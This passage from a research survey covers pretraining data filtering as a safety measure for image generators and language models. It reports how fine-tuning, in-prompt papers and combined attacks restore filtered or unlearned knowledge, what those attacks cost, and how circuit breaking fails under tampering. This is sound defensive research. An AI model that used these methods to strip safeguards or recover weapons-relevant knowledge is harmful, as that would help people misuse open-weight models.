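| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The effect levels off quickly. The first 1.2 per cent of unsafe data adds about four points, while going from 5 to 9.6 per cent adds less than one. A weak filter that removes half the unsafe pictures from a badly contaminated dataset would therefore achieve very little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last few per cent. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates, from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent for the cleanest model, but the same overall pattern. A model three times as large gave similar results.

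#### Proportion or number

In most datasets, a higher share of unsafe pictures also means a larger number of them. The smaller datasets make it possible to test the effects of share and number separately. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, the unsafe rate is 20.6 per cent in a dataset of eight million pictures and 26.2 per cent in a dataset of one million. With the share held at 1.2 per cent, cutting the dataset from eight million to one million makes no statistically significant difference to the rate. The rate does rise at 100,000 pictures, possibly because such a small dataset lacks variety.

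The share of unsafe pictures might matter only because it determines how often the model is trained on one. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 pictures at a time, which makes 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, whatever the size of the dataset. About 310,000 of those are unsafe at a share of 1.2 per cent, and about 2.5 million at 9.6 per cent.

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the share of unsafe pictures in the training data matters more than their number. Doubling the training length of a model whose data contained 0.6 per cent unsafe pictures also doubled its exposure to them, but its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent. At the normal training length, doubling the share to 1.2 per cent added 1.6 percentage points, and raising it to 9.6 per cent added 7.0. The extended model was a single run and each figure has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so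 the 7-point rise is much firmer evidence than the 1.6-point rise. For a developer, the filter's error rate therefore matters more than the number of unsafe pictures it misses.

#### Safe and adversarial prompts

On safe prompts, all seven models produced between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent unsafe pictures, with no clear relation to the training data. On adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3 per cent with clean data to 22.8, 28.2 and 29.2 per cent.

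This is probably because the model learns from captioned pictures. If the captions on unsafe pictures describe their content, the model learns to draw such content when a prompt resembles those captions. A request for a bowl of fruit doesn't resemble them. With only 1,000 safe prompts, though, the test could easily miss a rare failure. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one about a picnic, most noticeably with women.

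#### The cost in quality

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality. One of their measures, FID, compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The fully filtered model scored 28.1, and the model trained on all the data scored 27.9. Scores for matching the prompt and for human preference also barely changed.

This is encouraging, but the filter removed only 1.2 per cent of the data, compared with about 5 per cent for DALL·E 2. The scores are also averages over 30,000 ordinary captions, so they could hide worse images of a few subjects.

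### The unsafe pictures that filtering doesn't prevent

A model trained only on pictures that LlavaGuard classified as safe still produced unsafe pictures for one prompt in six. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe pictures, Friedrich and colleagues ran three more classifiers over the data and kept only the pictures that all four classified as safe. This removed another 14.7 per cent of the dataset, but the share of prompts that produced unsafe pictures fell only to 13.6 per cent.

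Even that drop is uncertain, because the ordinary filtered model's average rate varied between 14.5 and 19.3 per cent when the researchers retrained it with different random starting points. Across those runs it averaged 17.7 per cent, against 21.8 for the unfiltered model, so the evidence for filtering is stronger than the evidence for using the stricter filter.

A model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web did worse, at 23.1 per cent, which suggests that AI-generated training pictures were not the cause.

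Changing the text encoder helped more. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP, a widely used encoder, to represent a sentence without its inappropriate part. With this encoder and filtered data, the unsafe rate was 9.6 per cent. With ordinary CLIP it was 14.7 per cent, so about five points of the improvement came from the safety training and the rest from switching to CLIP. With Safe-CLIP and unfiltered data the rate was 13.0 per cent, which means the in-training constraint on the encoder and the data filtering each lowered the rate.

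Picture quality was almost the same with either version of CLIP, but safety training can damage an encoder's other uses. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) attribute this damage to methods that push every unsafe concept towards a fixed safe target. They instead moved each concept to its nearest safe alternative, which recovered up to 8.0 per cent in accuracy at classifying pictures without task-specific training.

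The remaining risk is also spread over many prompts. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts 16 times each through the filtered model. No picture was unsafe for 57 per cent of the prompts, every picture was unsafe for 2 per cent, and the result depended on the random noise for about 40 per cent. A user who keeps trying will therefore get an unsafe picture from far more prompts than the rate for a single attempt suggests.

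### Making unsafe pictures from safe parts

Friedrich and colleagues think the image model composes unsafe pictures from parts that were safe on their own. A model that has learned about people, kitchen knives and red paint from harmless pictures has most of what it needs to draw a stabbing.

This explanation rests on ruling out others. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed were too rare to account for the rate of unsafe outputs, and AI-generated data wasn't responsible. Removing the direction in the encoder's numbers that best separated unsafe from safe prompts did not lower the rate.

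Part of the unsafe rate may arise because the judge sometimes flags badly drawn pictures as unsafe. A quarter of the way through training, the model trained on clean data had an unsafe rate of about 30 per cent, twice its final rate on the same prompts. It was probably no better at composing dangerous scenes at that stage than at the end. In a separate test, excessive fine-tuning ruined a model's pictures, and the judge also flagged the resulting artefacts.

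Other experiments do show that image generators can combine familiar features in new ways. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small models on simple shapes and asked for combinations that were missing from the data. Training on many different combinations helped more than training on many examples of a few. But the models did not generalize far beyond the values in their training data. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they could reliably draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels but not 27.

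*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) proposes an explanation for how some models could draw more objects than any training picture contained. In those models, each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the relevant part of the instructions, so the model could fill in one region without having seen the whole scene in training. When Bradley forced a failing model to work this way, it succeeded too.

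If models recombine familiar parts but rarely invent new ones, filtering should work best on things with a distinctive appearance. The results by category fit this. The amount of nudity and sexual content in outputs closely tracked the share of unsafe training data, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relation to it. Whether a scene is humiliating, for example, depends on how ordinary things are arranged. The number of pictures in a category was a poor guide to its effect. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe data but contributed only 0.8 of the four points added by the first 1.2 per cent, whereas nudity made up 27.9 per cent and contributed 1.8.

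#### Removing one of the parts

Removing known child sexual abuse images from training data may not stop a model from generating new ones if it can combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested this idea with a harmless proxy subject, a child wearing glasses. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. The best flagged 94 per cent of the pictures with children, but also 35 per cent of those without. Training a model on the filtered data made the proxy subject harder to generate, but a tester still needed at most 12 prompts to get it. After a short fine-tuning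 run, it took roughly as many prompts as with an unfiltered model.

Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make the problem worse, since more pictures of children would get past the filter. The dose experiment suggests otherwise, because the proportion of unwanted pictures mattered rather than their number, but it tested pictures of other subjects.

They also simulated a perfect filter with a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. No prompt produced the character, but after fine-tuning on 200 pictures of it, the model could draw it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. Perfect filtering therefore stopped people who could only write prompts, but not someone who could change the weights.

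The filter had side effects that mostly didn't show up in the usual quality scores. In one of the two datasets, the model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had children in them. Women drawn for the prompt "mother" looked older. A broader filter can prevent more, but it can also make the model less useful to most users. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier team that removed every picture of a person and then couldn't get the model to draw anyone.

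### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune an image generator to make its pictures more attractive. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models this way, on about 3,000 high-quality pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe, every model became less safe.

| Unsafe share of training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
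| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Of these models, the one trained on the cleanest data lost the most safety, 8.7 points, and ended up about as safe as the model with 5 per cent unsafe data had been at the start. It was still the safest of the four, but its lead over the least safe shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The model with the Safe-CLIP encoder became less safe by a similar amount in a shorter run, going from 9.2 to 18.6 per cent.

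In a language model, such a rise would suggest hidden knowledge, but Friedrich and colleagues propose that fine-tuning may have made these image generators better at drawing in general, so their unsafe pictures became more realistic and the judge recognised more of them. Better drawing could also explain why newer open-weight generators tend to score worse on the test, by about six points a year. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

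Safeguards added after pretraining have the same weakness. *SPQR* (2025) tests several methods for suppressing unsafe concepts in trained generators and finds that fine-tuning on harmless pictures can bring the concepts back. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) examines the same problem. A customer who fine-tunes a generator just to get a particular drawing style could therefore weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

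Black Forest Labs now combines these measures in its open-weight generators. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filters pornography, nudity and known abuse images from the training data, partly to stop users from combining lawful features into an unlawful picture. The company then fine-tunes the models to suppress certain concepts, which reduced successful attacks by 77 to 98 per cent in an outside firm's tests. The tests did not measure how well the safeguards survive further fine-tuning, though the company expects removing them to take more expertise, data and computation than with other models.

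## Removing biology text from a language model

In a large experiment, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models without the biology text most relevant to weapons. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not give the models the missing knowledge, and fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers gave them only part of it. This is more encouraging than the result for image generators, which became less safe when researchers fine-tuned them on harmless pictures, even if the original training data was clean.

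Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages. The last 50 billion, in a stage called annealing, were half web pages and half a mix of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions with answers. One run took about five days on 128 H100 processors. The computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000, which helps explain why few groups outside large companies have tested filtering in this way.

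### Choosing what to remove

To build a filter, the researchers took examples of the target knowledge from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of exam questions on weapons-related knowledge. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, comes with 24,453 papers on the target subjects and 66,360 on general biology. The target papers are a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, so researchers can publish their results in detail.

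The filter's first step is a keyword list. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the target papers. They kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its appearances in the two collections. The final list has 6,178 terms, including many virus names but also words like "bioinformatics". This step flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. On labelled test documents, it caught 98 per cent of those on the target subjects, but 42 per cent of the documents it flagged were about something else. When the test included a greater number of ordinary web pages, 56 per cent of the flagged documents were false alarms.

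The second step is a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, including target papers machine-rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, because relevant knowledge also appears outside journals. The filter removes a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold chosen to miss as little as possible. It removed 4.96 per cent of the annealing documents, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02 per cent.

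Most of the reported results come from two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes every document the list flags. In pretraining, it removed 8.42 per cent of the documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. The weak filter works the same way in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing, which restores some flagged documents.

Using both filtering steps throughout takes 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. About two thirds of that went to using larger language models to prepare examples for the classifier. A developer prepares these examples only once, so the percentage could be lower for a bigger training run.

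### Two versions of the same exam

WMDP-Bio is an exam of 1,273 questions with four options each. They cover virology, the genetic modification of viruses and the history of bioterrorism, among other subjects. One is about why it can be hard to tell a deliberate attack from a natural epidemic. The exam tests factual knowledge and doesn't show whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work.

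A model can get many of the answers right without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when they received the options without the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly in this way and kept the other 868. The unfiltered model scored 73 per cent on the dropped questions and 43 per cent on the rest.

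The researchers also used a cloze version, in which the model never receives the four options together. The tester places each option after the question in turn and calculates its average log probability:

score(option) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token i | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The number of tokens in the option is n, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by n keeps long options from scoring lower just because they are long. For example, a ten-token option with a total log probability of −15 scores −1.5, which is higher than the −2 scored by a four-token option with a total of −8. This version uses 1,076 of the questions and leaves out those that make sense only with all the options in view, such as ones that include "all of the above".

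The two versions give different impressions of the filter:

| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models do little or no better than guessing on the cloze version, but on multiple choice they keep at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. One likely reason is that a model with a general grasp of biology can rule out an implausible option when it sees all four, even if it could not have produced the right answer. The cloze score is therefore better evidence that specific facts are missing. But the cloze test is hard, with even the unfiltered model scoring only 36 per cent, so it could miss partial knowledge.

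The filter might also have lowered the scores by removing practice questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with exams. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any flagged by the keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the biology questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

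#### The cost to other knowledge

MMLU is a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and the average in the table combines it with three tests of common sense and reading. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter made almost no difference. The weakly filtered model scored seven points higher on one of the reading tests, but the removal of virology papers is unlikely to explain that gain. Scores probably vary somewhat between training runs, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

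These results are good for most users but may not hold for doctors. The researchers scored school and college biology separately, and left virology and medical genetics out of that score because those subjects overlap with WMDP. The filter also removed a lot of ordinary medical research. Two randomly chosen papers that failed both filtering steps were about Crohn's disease and hepatitis B. A model trained without such papers may well give worse answers about infections, while its scores on the general tests would barely change.

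The two-step filter also made some much stranger mistakes, removing a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high rate of false alarms, though they did not measure it on the real training data. They expect better filters to remove far less.

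### Circuit breaking

To compare filtering with an in-training constraint, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This is a form of unlearning that an earlier comparison had found to be the most resistant to tampering. It works on activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The developer trains small additions to the weights so that text on the target subject produces very different activations from before, while other text produces nearly the same ones. In simplified form, the loss is

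loss = a × distance(new, old) on harmless text + b × max(0, cosine(new, old)) on target text

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, and the second pushes its processing of the target subject in an unrelated direction. The developer chooses a and b to balance the two terms. RMU, an unlearning method published with WMDP, also works by disturbing activations.

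The researchers also tested a second version with latent adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly alters the model's activations to draw out the unwanted knowledge and the model learns not to output it even then. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

On ordinary questions, circuit breaking and filtering produced similar scores, with circuit breaking slightly lower on multiple choice and filtering slightly lower on the cloze version. Their effects on general ability were similarly small.

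Attacks through the prompt also gave mixed results. When the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking resisted the attack better. Filtering did better on average than circuit breaking against a prompt that a program had optimised to raise the model's score. When the researchers altered the activations directly, filtering failed on the multiple-choice test but not on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that this attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice exams rather than uncovering hidden biology knowledge.

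A developer can use data filtering and circuit breaking on the same model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the sample questions and the altered activations, and the other results stayed about the same.

### Fine-tuning on harmless and relevant text

The difference between the two safeguards became much clearer when the researchers trained the models further, first on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the biology scores of the models that used it rose again even though the articles didn't teach the subject. The knowledge had therefore still been in the weights. The filtered models' scores didn't change.

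A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident. It would be much less likely to undo the data filter, because its documents would need to cover the subject the filter removed.

For adversarial fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model on the WMDP target papers in two passes, 305 million tokens in total. Two of the four attacks changed all the weights, and the other two trained a small set of added weights. The runs lasted up to about 10,000 steps of some 33,000 tokens each, an eighth as many tokens per step as in Maiwald and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

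This was still a longer test than earlier attempts to draw out biological knowledge from comparable models. None of those ran for more than 3,000 steps, and many ran for fewer than 100. The attack also used especially relevant text, because exam questions had been drawn from some of the same papers. That overlap helped the filter too, since its keyword list came from the same collection. A developer trying to remove truly dangerous knowledge, or a person trying to restore it, may have a less complete set of examples.

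Circuit breaking failed early in the attack, and the model's scores returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models' scores rose more slowly and did not reach that level.

#### Was the lost score recovered?

In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one after about 300 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues instead write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps or 305 million tokens. The tests stopped at 305 million tokens, so that figure doesn't show how much training a full recovery would take.

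The disagreement may come partly from comparing the filtered model with different baselines. The unfiltered model also improved when it trained on the papers, so a filtered model could approach the unfiltered model's original score but still trail an unfiltered model given the same extra training. The original score matters more for judging misuse, because it shows whether a tamperer has regained what the developer removed. The comparison after equal training better shows how much the missing text still matters.

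#### Teaching the model falsehoods

If a lack of correct information makes a model resistant, false information might make it more resistant. To test this, the researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the target papers with errors. One set had errors a layperson wouldn't notice, and another was radically altered. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data.

On the multiple-choice tests, the models learned the real material slightly more slowly, but the other tests showed no improvement over filtering. In several cases the false papers raised a filtered model's score. The researchers suggest that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Each paper also contained its own separate errors, so together the papers didn't form a consistent set of false beliefs.

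### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of target papers. The model being tested received only the question in the closed-book version, while the open-book version also included the abstract containing the answer.

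The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it. The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge helps a model understand an abstract. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from.

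The researchers then combined the two kinds of attack by fine-tuning the models and giving them the abstract. No defence they tested withstood this. That fits the separate results, since fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the abstract makes up for what the filter removed. Filtering and circuit breaking together therefore protect an open-weight model against more kinds of attack than either does alone, but not against someone who combines the two attacks.

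The open-book test is easier for the model than real research. It always supplies the right abstract, whereas a real search returns many irrelevant or conflicting pages. Answering a question about an abstract is also much simpler than using a collection of papers to plan an experiment. The test shows that filtered models can use a missing fact once they have it, but it doesn't measure how much they would help with a long project.

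A model trained without biology text can still use such text when it is supplied in the prompt, which can be useful when a provider serves the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get good answers from a model that otherwise has little knowledge of the subject. Other users could still paste in the papers themselves, so the provider would also need an output classifier to block the resulting answers.

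### Is 300 million tokens enough?

The attack is cheap to run. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run would take about ten hours on a single H200 processor, which would cost $50 at $5 an hour. The rule of thumb for computation gives about $42. The filtered models had only partly recovered by the end of the run, but continuing it would add little to the cost.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is a weak barrier, because someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. They argue that finding good training text is harder. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers infer that a suitable collection could cost a misuser tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

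The comparison with WMDP probably overstates the expense in one respect, because the $200,000 also paid for writing exams, which a tamperer doesn't need. The barrier is low for subjects where the relevant papers are public and easy to recognise, and high where the important knowledge is scattered, secret or unwritten. Maiwald and colleagues' $50 estimate covers computation and assumes that the tamperer already has a suitable dataset, so it doesn't conflict with the higher estimate, which is for obtaining the text. But once someone publishes such a dataset, nobody else has to pay to collect it.

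Even the amount of fine-tuning needed is less certain than a single test suggests. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), two versions of the strongly filtered model gave the same answers before fine-tuning, but one scored 8.7 points higher after the same short run. For the unfiltered model, the difference was 17.3 points. How fast a model learns therefore depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what it knows. A model that lacks the knowledge may learn it faster than the usual test suggests, and a model that has it may look resistant.

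By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, had also become more critical of it, worrying that it had presented filtering too favorably and should have stressed that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. The paper had played down the danger of models with search tools, on the grounds that people could use the same tools without a model. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of 2025. A team of AI agents greatly helps even someone who already knows how to program, and it could likewise help someone who already has the relevant biology papers.

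O'Brien's change of mind is about what the results mean for safety, and the measurements still stand. Filtering withstood far more fine-tuning than circuit breaking did, and it remains useful against people with little data or skill. It doesn't justify releasing a model that would be dangerous once someone had spent a few hundred dollars on computation and found the right papers. Some newer methods may make the removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, for example, restoring medical knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens after it was suppressed during pretraining as it did after filtering alone.

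### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several classifiers, trained models from scratch with and without the flagged documents, and tested them on WMDP questions. They started from a larger pool for the filtered dataset so that both datasets had the same number of documents.

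At the threshold they chose, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

On the same scale, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced multiple-choice performance by 42 per cent and their weak filter by 50 per cent. The comparison is rough because the questions, models and filters all differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model also performed poorly on the material, so the reduction of a third amounts to fewer than three extra wrong answers per hundred questions.

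The filter did not significantly reduce performance on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, and some other filter thresholds did lower them. When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology, as one would expect for the subjects closest to the text being removed.

Chen and colleagues compared classifiers, first by testing each one on artificial documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what to flag, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. Running the large model over the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used it only to check the documents that the small one flagged. Surprisingly, this worked worse than using the small classifier alone. Models trained on the resulting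 data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data, so the combined filter had failed.

The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents. Their result suggests that choosing a filter by its classification score alone is risky. A developer can be sure that a filter works only by training a model on the filtered data, which is the expensive step.

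Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning and supplying information in the prompt for future work. Their experiment therefore supports the finding that filtering can reduce a model's knowledge with little loss of other abilities, but it adds no evidence about tamper resistance.

### Could a capable model work out what is missing?

A model trained on most of chemistry and biology might be able to work out a dangerous procedure that was not in its training data. A developer could then prevent this only by removing much more science or by making the model worse at reasoning, and either would make it less useful. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues warn more generally that language models may combine harmless knowledge and abilities into unsafe behaviour, so a developer needs to do more than make the training data safe. Image generators seem to do something similar when they compose violent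 scenes from harmless parts.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are too weak to settle the matter, because a stronger model would have more general knowledge to reason from. The unfiltered model scored 53 per cent on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scored 72 per cent. The researchers had stopped training once their model passed 50 per cent, to save money for more filtering experiments.

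*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) offers more direct evidence, mostly from simpler subjects. Marosi and Antal trained small chess models on games in which no check occurred. A player whose king is in check must deal with the threat at once. They then gave the models positions from new games, just after the first check. The models ranked the human player's actual reply above all other legal moves in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models with full training.

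So the models could judge replies to check almost normally without ever having seen one, but they were much worse at telling which moves were legal. In another experiment, a model trained on games that included checks but received no training signal on the replies. It gave 48 per cent of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 per cent for a fully trained model. When the researchers restored the signal, the model corrected a large part of this error within a million tokens, less than 1 per cent of what a new model needed to learn the skill. It had already learned most of what it needed from the rest of the game, and mainly lacked the rule that a player must respond to check.

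Marosi and Antal found similar savings in language models with 7 billion weights. They removed 97 per cent of the text about Rust, a programming language, from one model's training data. The model predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, against 76 per cent for an unfiltered model at the same stage of training. After they restored the missing text, the model closed half of the gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

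They also withheld the training signal for the names of capital cities. Two models regained this knowledge from their final checkpoints with 1.8 and 1.1 per cent of the tokens that a new model would have needed. To test whether a model late in training simply learns everything faster, the researchers also taught one of them a list of countries with the capitals scrambled. This took 12 times as many tokens as the true list, so the model must have picked up something about the real capitals from the rest of its training.

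#### Why better models relearn more cheaply

Marosi and Antal found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models becomes easier to close as both improve, even though it widens. The widening can make filtering seem more effective on better models. They measure a model's progress in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its score on the withheld skill. How easy the gap is to close depends on how far an unfiltered model at the same stage of training has passed the score that the filtered model needs to reach.

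Suppose that score is 60 per cent. An ordinary model that scores 80 per cent is about one unit above it, and one that scores 92 per cent is about two units above it. In chess and web text, each extra unit cut the tokens needed for relearning by a factor of about ten. If the same relation holds for biology, a filtered version of the stronger model would need about a tenth as much text to relearn the subject as a filtered version of the weaker one, so filtering would become easier to undo as models improve.

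The results still favour filtering over unlearning. Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and then unlearned it. For grammar in web text, the advantage was smaller and sometimes absent (ratios from 0.8 to 2.7), partly because unlearning had not removed the skill completely.

Marosi and Antal point out that the attack on the filtered biology models used only 0.055 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, whereas they continued training their Rust model for up to 13 per cent of its original length. But the biology attack used only relevant papers, while Rust made up about 0.2 per cent of the text in the Rust model's additional training. The Rust text therefore came to roughly 0.03 per cent of the original training, less than the share in the biology attack. The biology models' slower recovery may have more to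 do with the subject. Rust shares much of its structure with other programming languages, and the Rust model's original training data also still contained 3 per cent of the Rust text.

Many answers in WMDP-Bio are the results of particular experiments, such as which immune response protected a group of mice. General biology can make some results more likely than others, but nobody can deduce them with certainty. Filtering should work less well on steps that a good chemist or biologist could plan from general principles, and a model that improves at science will be able to plan more of these steps.

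## Removing medical text token by token

A filter that judges whole documents has to keep or drop each one in full. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter dropped an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, presumably because of a few lines about the pandemic. A more lenient filter would have kept the article, including those lines. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens.

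They measured how much of each document was medical in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37 per cent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. Dropping the flagged documents would therefore remove as much harmless text as medical text. It would also leave in many documents that were more than a tenth medical, amounting to at least 19 per cent of the collection.

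Stray passages matter because models can learn from them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English pages but learned some basic French from the occasional quoted phrase.

### Masking and removal

A local newspaper might write, "After surgeons removed his inflamed appendix, the mayor opened the new bridge." A token classifier might label the words "surgeons removed his inflamed appendix" as medical. Rathi and Radford tested two ways of handling such words.

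| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | After surgeons removed his inflamed appendix, the mayor opened the new bridge. | Every word |
| Loss masking | After surgeons removed his inflamed appendix, the mayor opened the new bridge. | Every word except the five medical ones |
| Removal | After ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢, the mayor opened the new bridge. | Every word except the five medical ones |

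Both treatments multiply the loss on each token by a number m, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

loss = −Σ m(i) × log p(token i | the tokens before it)

With loss masking, the text about the appendix is still in the input when the model predicts "the mayor opened", so the model can learn a little about how medical words relate to other words. Removal prevents this by replacing each medical token with a placeholder, but the sentences then make less sense.

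### Finding the medical tokens

A large language model can sort documents into medical and non-medical fairly easily, but it is harder to label every token so that "insert the catheter" is treated as one medical phrase. Rathi and Radford obtained their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of a particular drug.

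The researchers used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of each feature and another picked out the medical ones. The researchers then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). They then added any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the features at all, so that in "insert the catheter", "insert" and "the" are labelled along with "catheter". They repeated this step until the labels stopped changing.

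Running a model with 9 billion weights over a whole training set would take too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards, because whether "virus" is a medical word can depend on what comes after it. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on a larger version of ModernBERT, the type of model that O'Brien and colleagues used. The classifier uses a fixed amount of compute per token, so its share of the total shrinks as the model being trained gets bigger.

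The researchers based their definition of medicine on the exams they planned to use. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry.

### Choosing a threshold

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and compared no filtering, document filtering, loss masking and token removal. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio commonly used to get the most out of a given amount of computation. The largest model therefore trained on about 36 billion tokens, a fifteenth as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models.

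The researchers compared document and token filtering at a range of thresholds, with each filter removing from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens. At each setting, they trained a model with 521 million weights and measured its loss on medical and biology papers. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering consistently raised biology loss by less. The document classifier had a higher F1 score (0.941) than the token classifier, though the scores are for different tasks. Even a perfect document classifier has to discard the harmless text on a page that also contains medical text.

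Lower thresholds made the models worse at both medical and other subjects, but the balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge improved as the models grew. The researchers argue that this is because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only most of the related harmless text, and a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. They used the threshold with the best F1 score for the main experiments.

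### Compute slowdown

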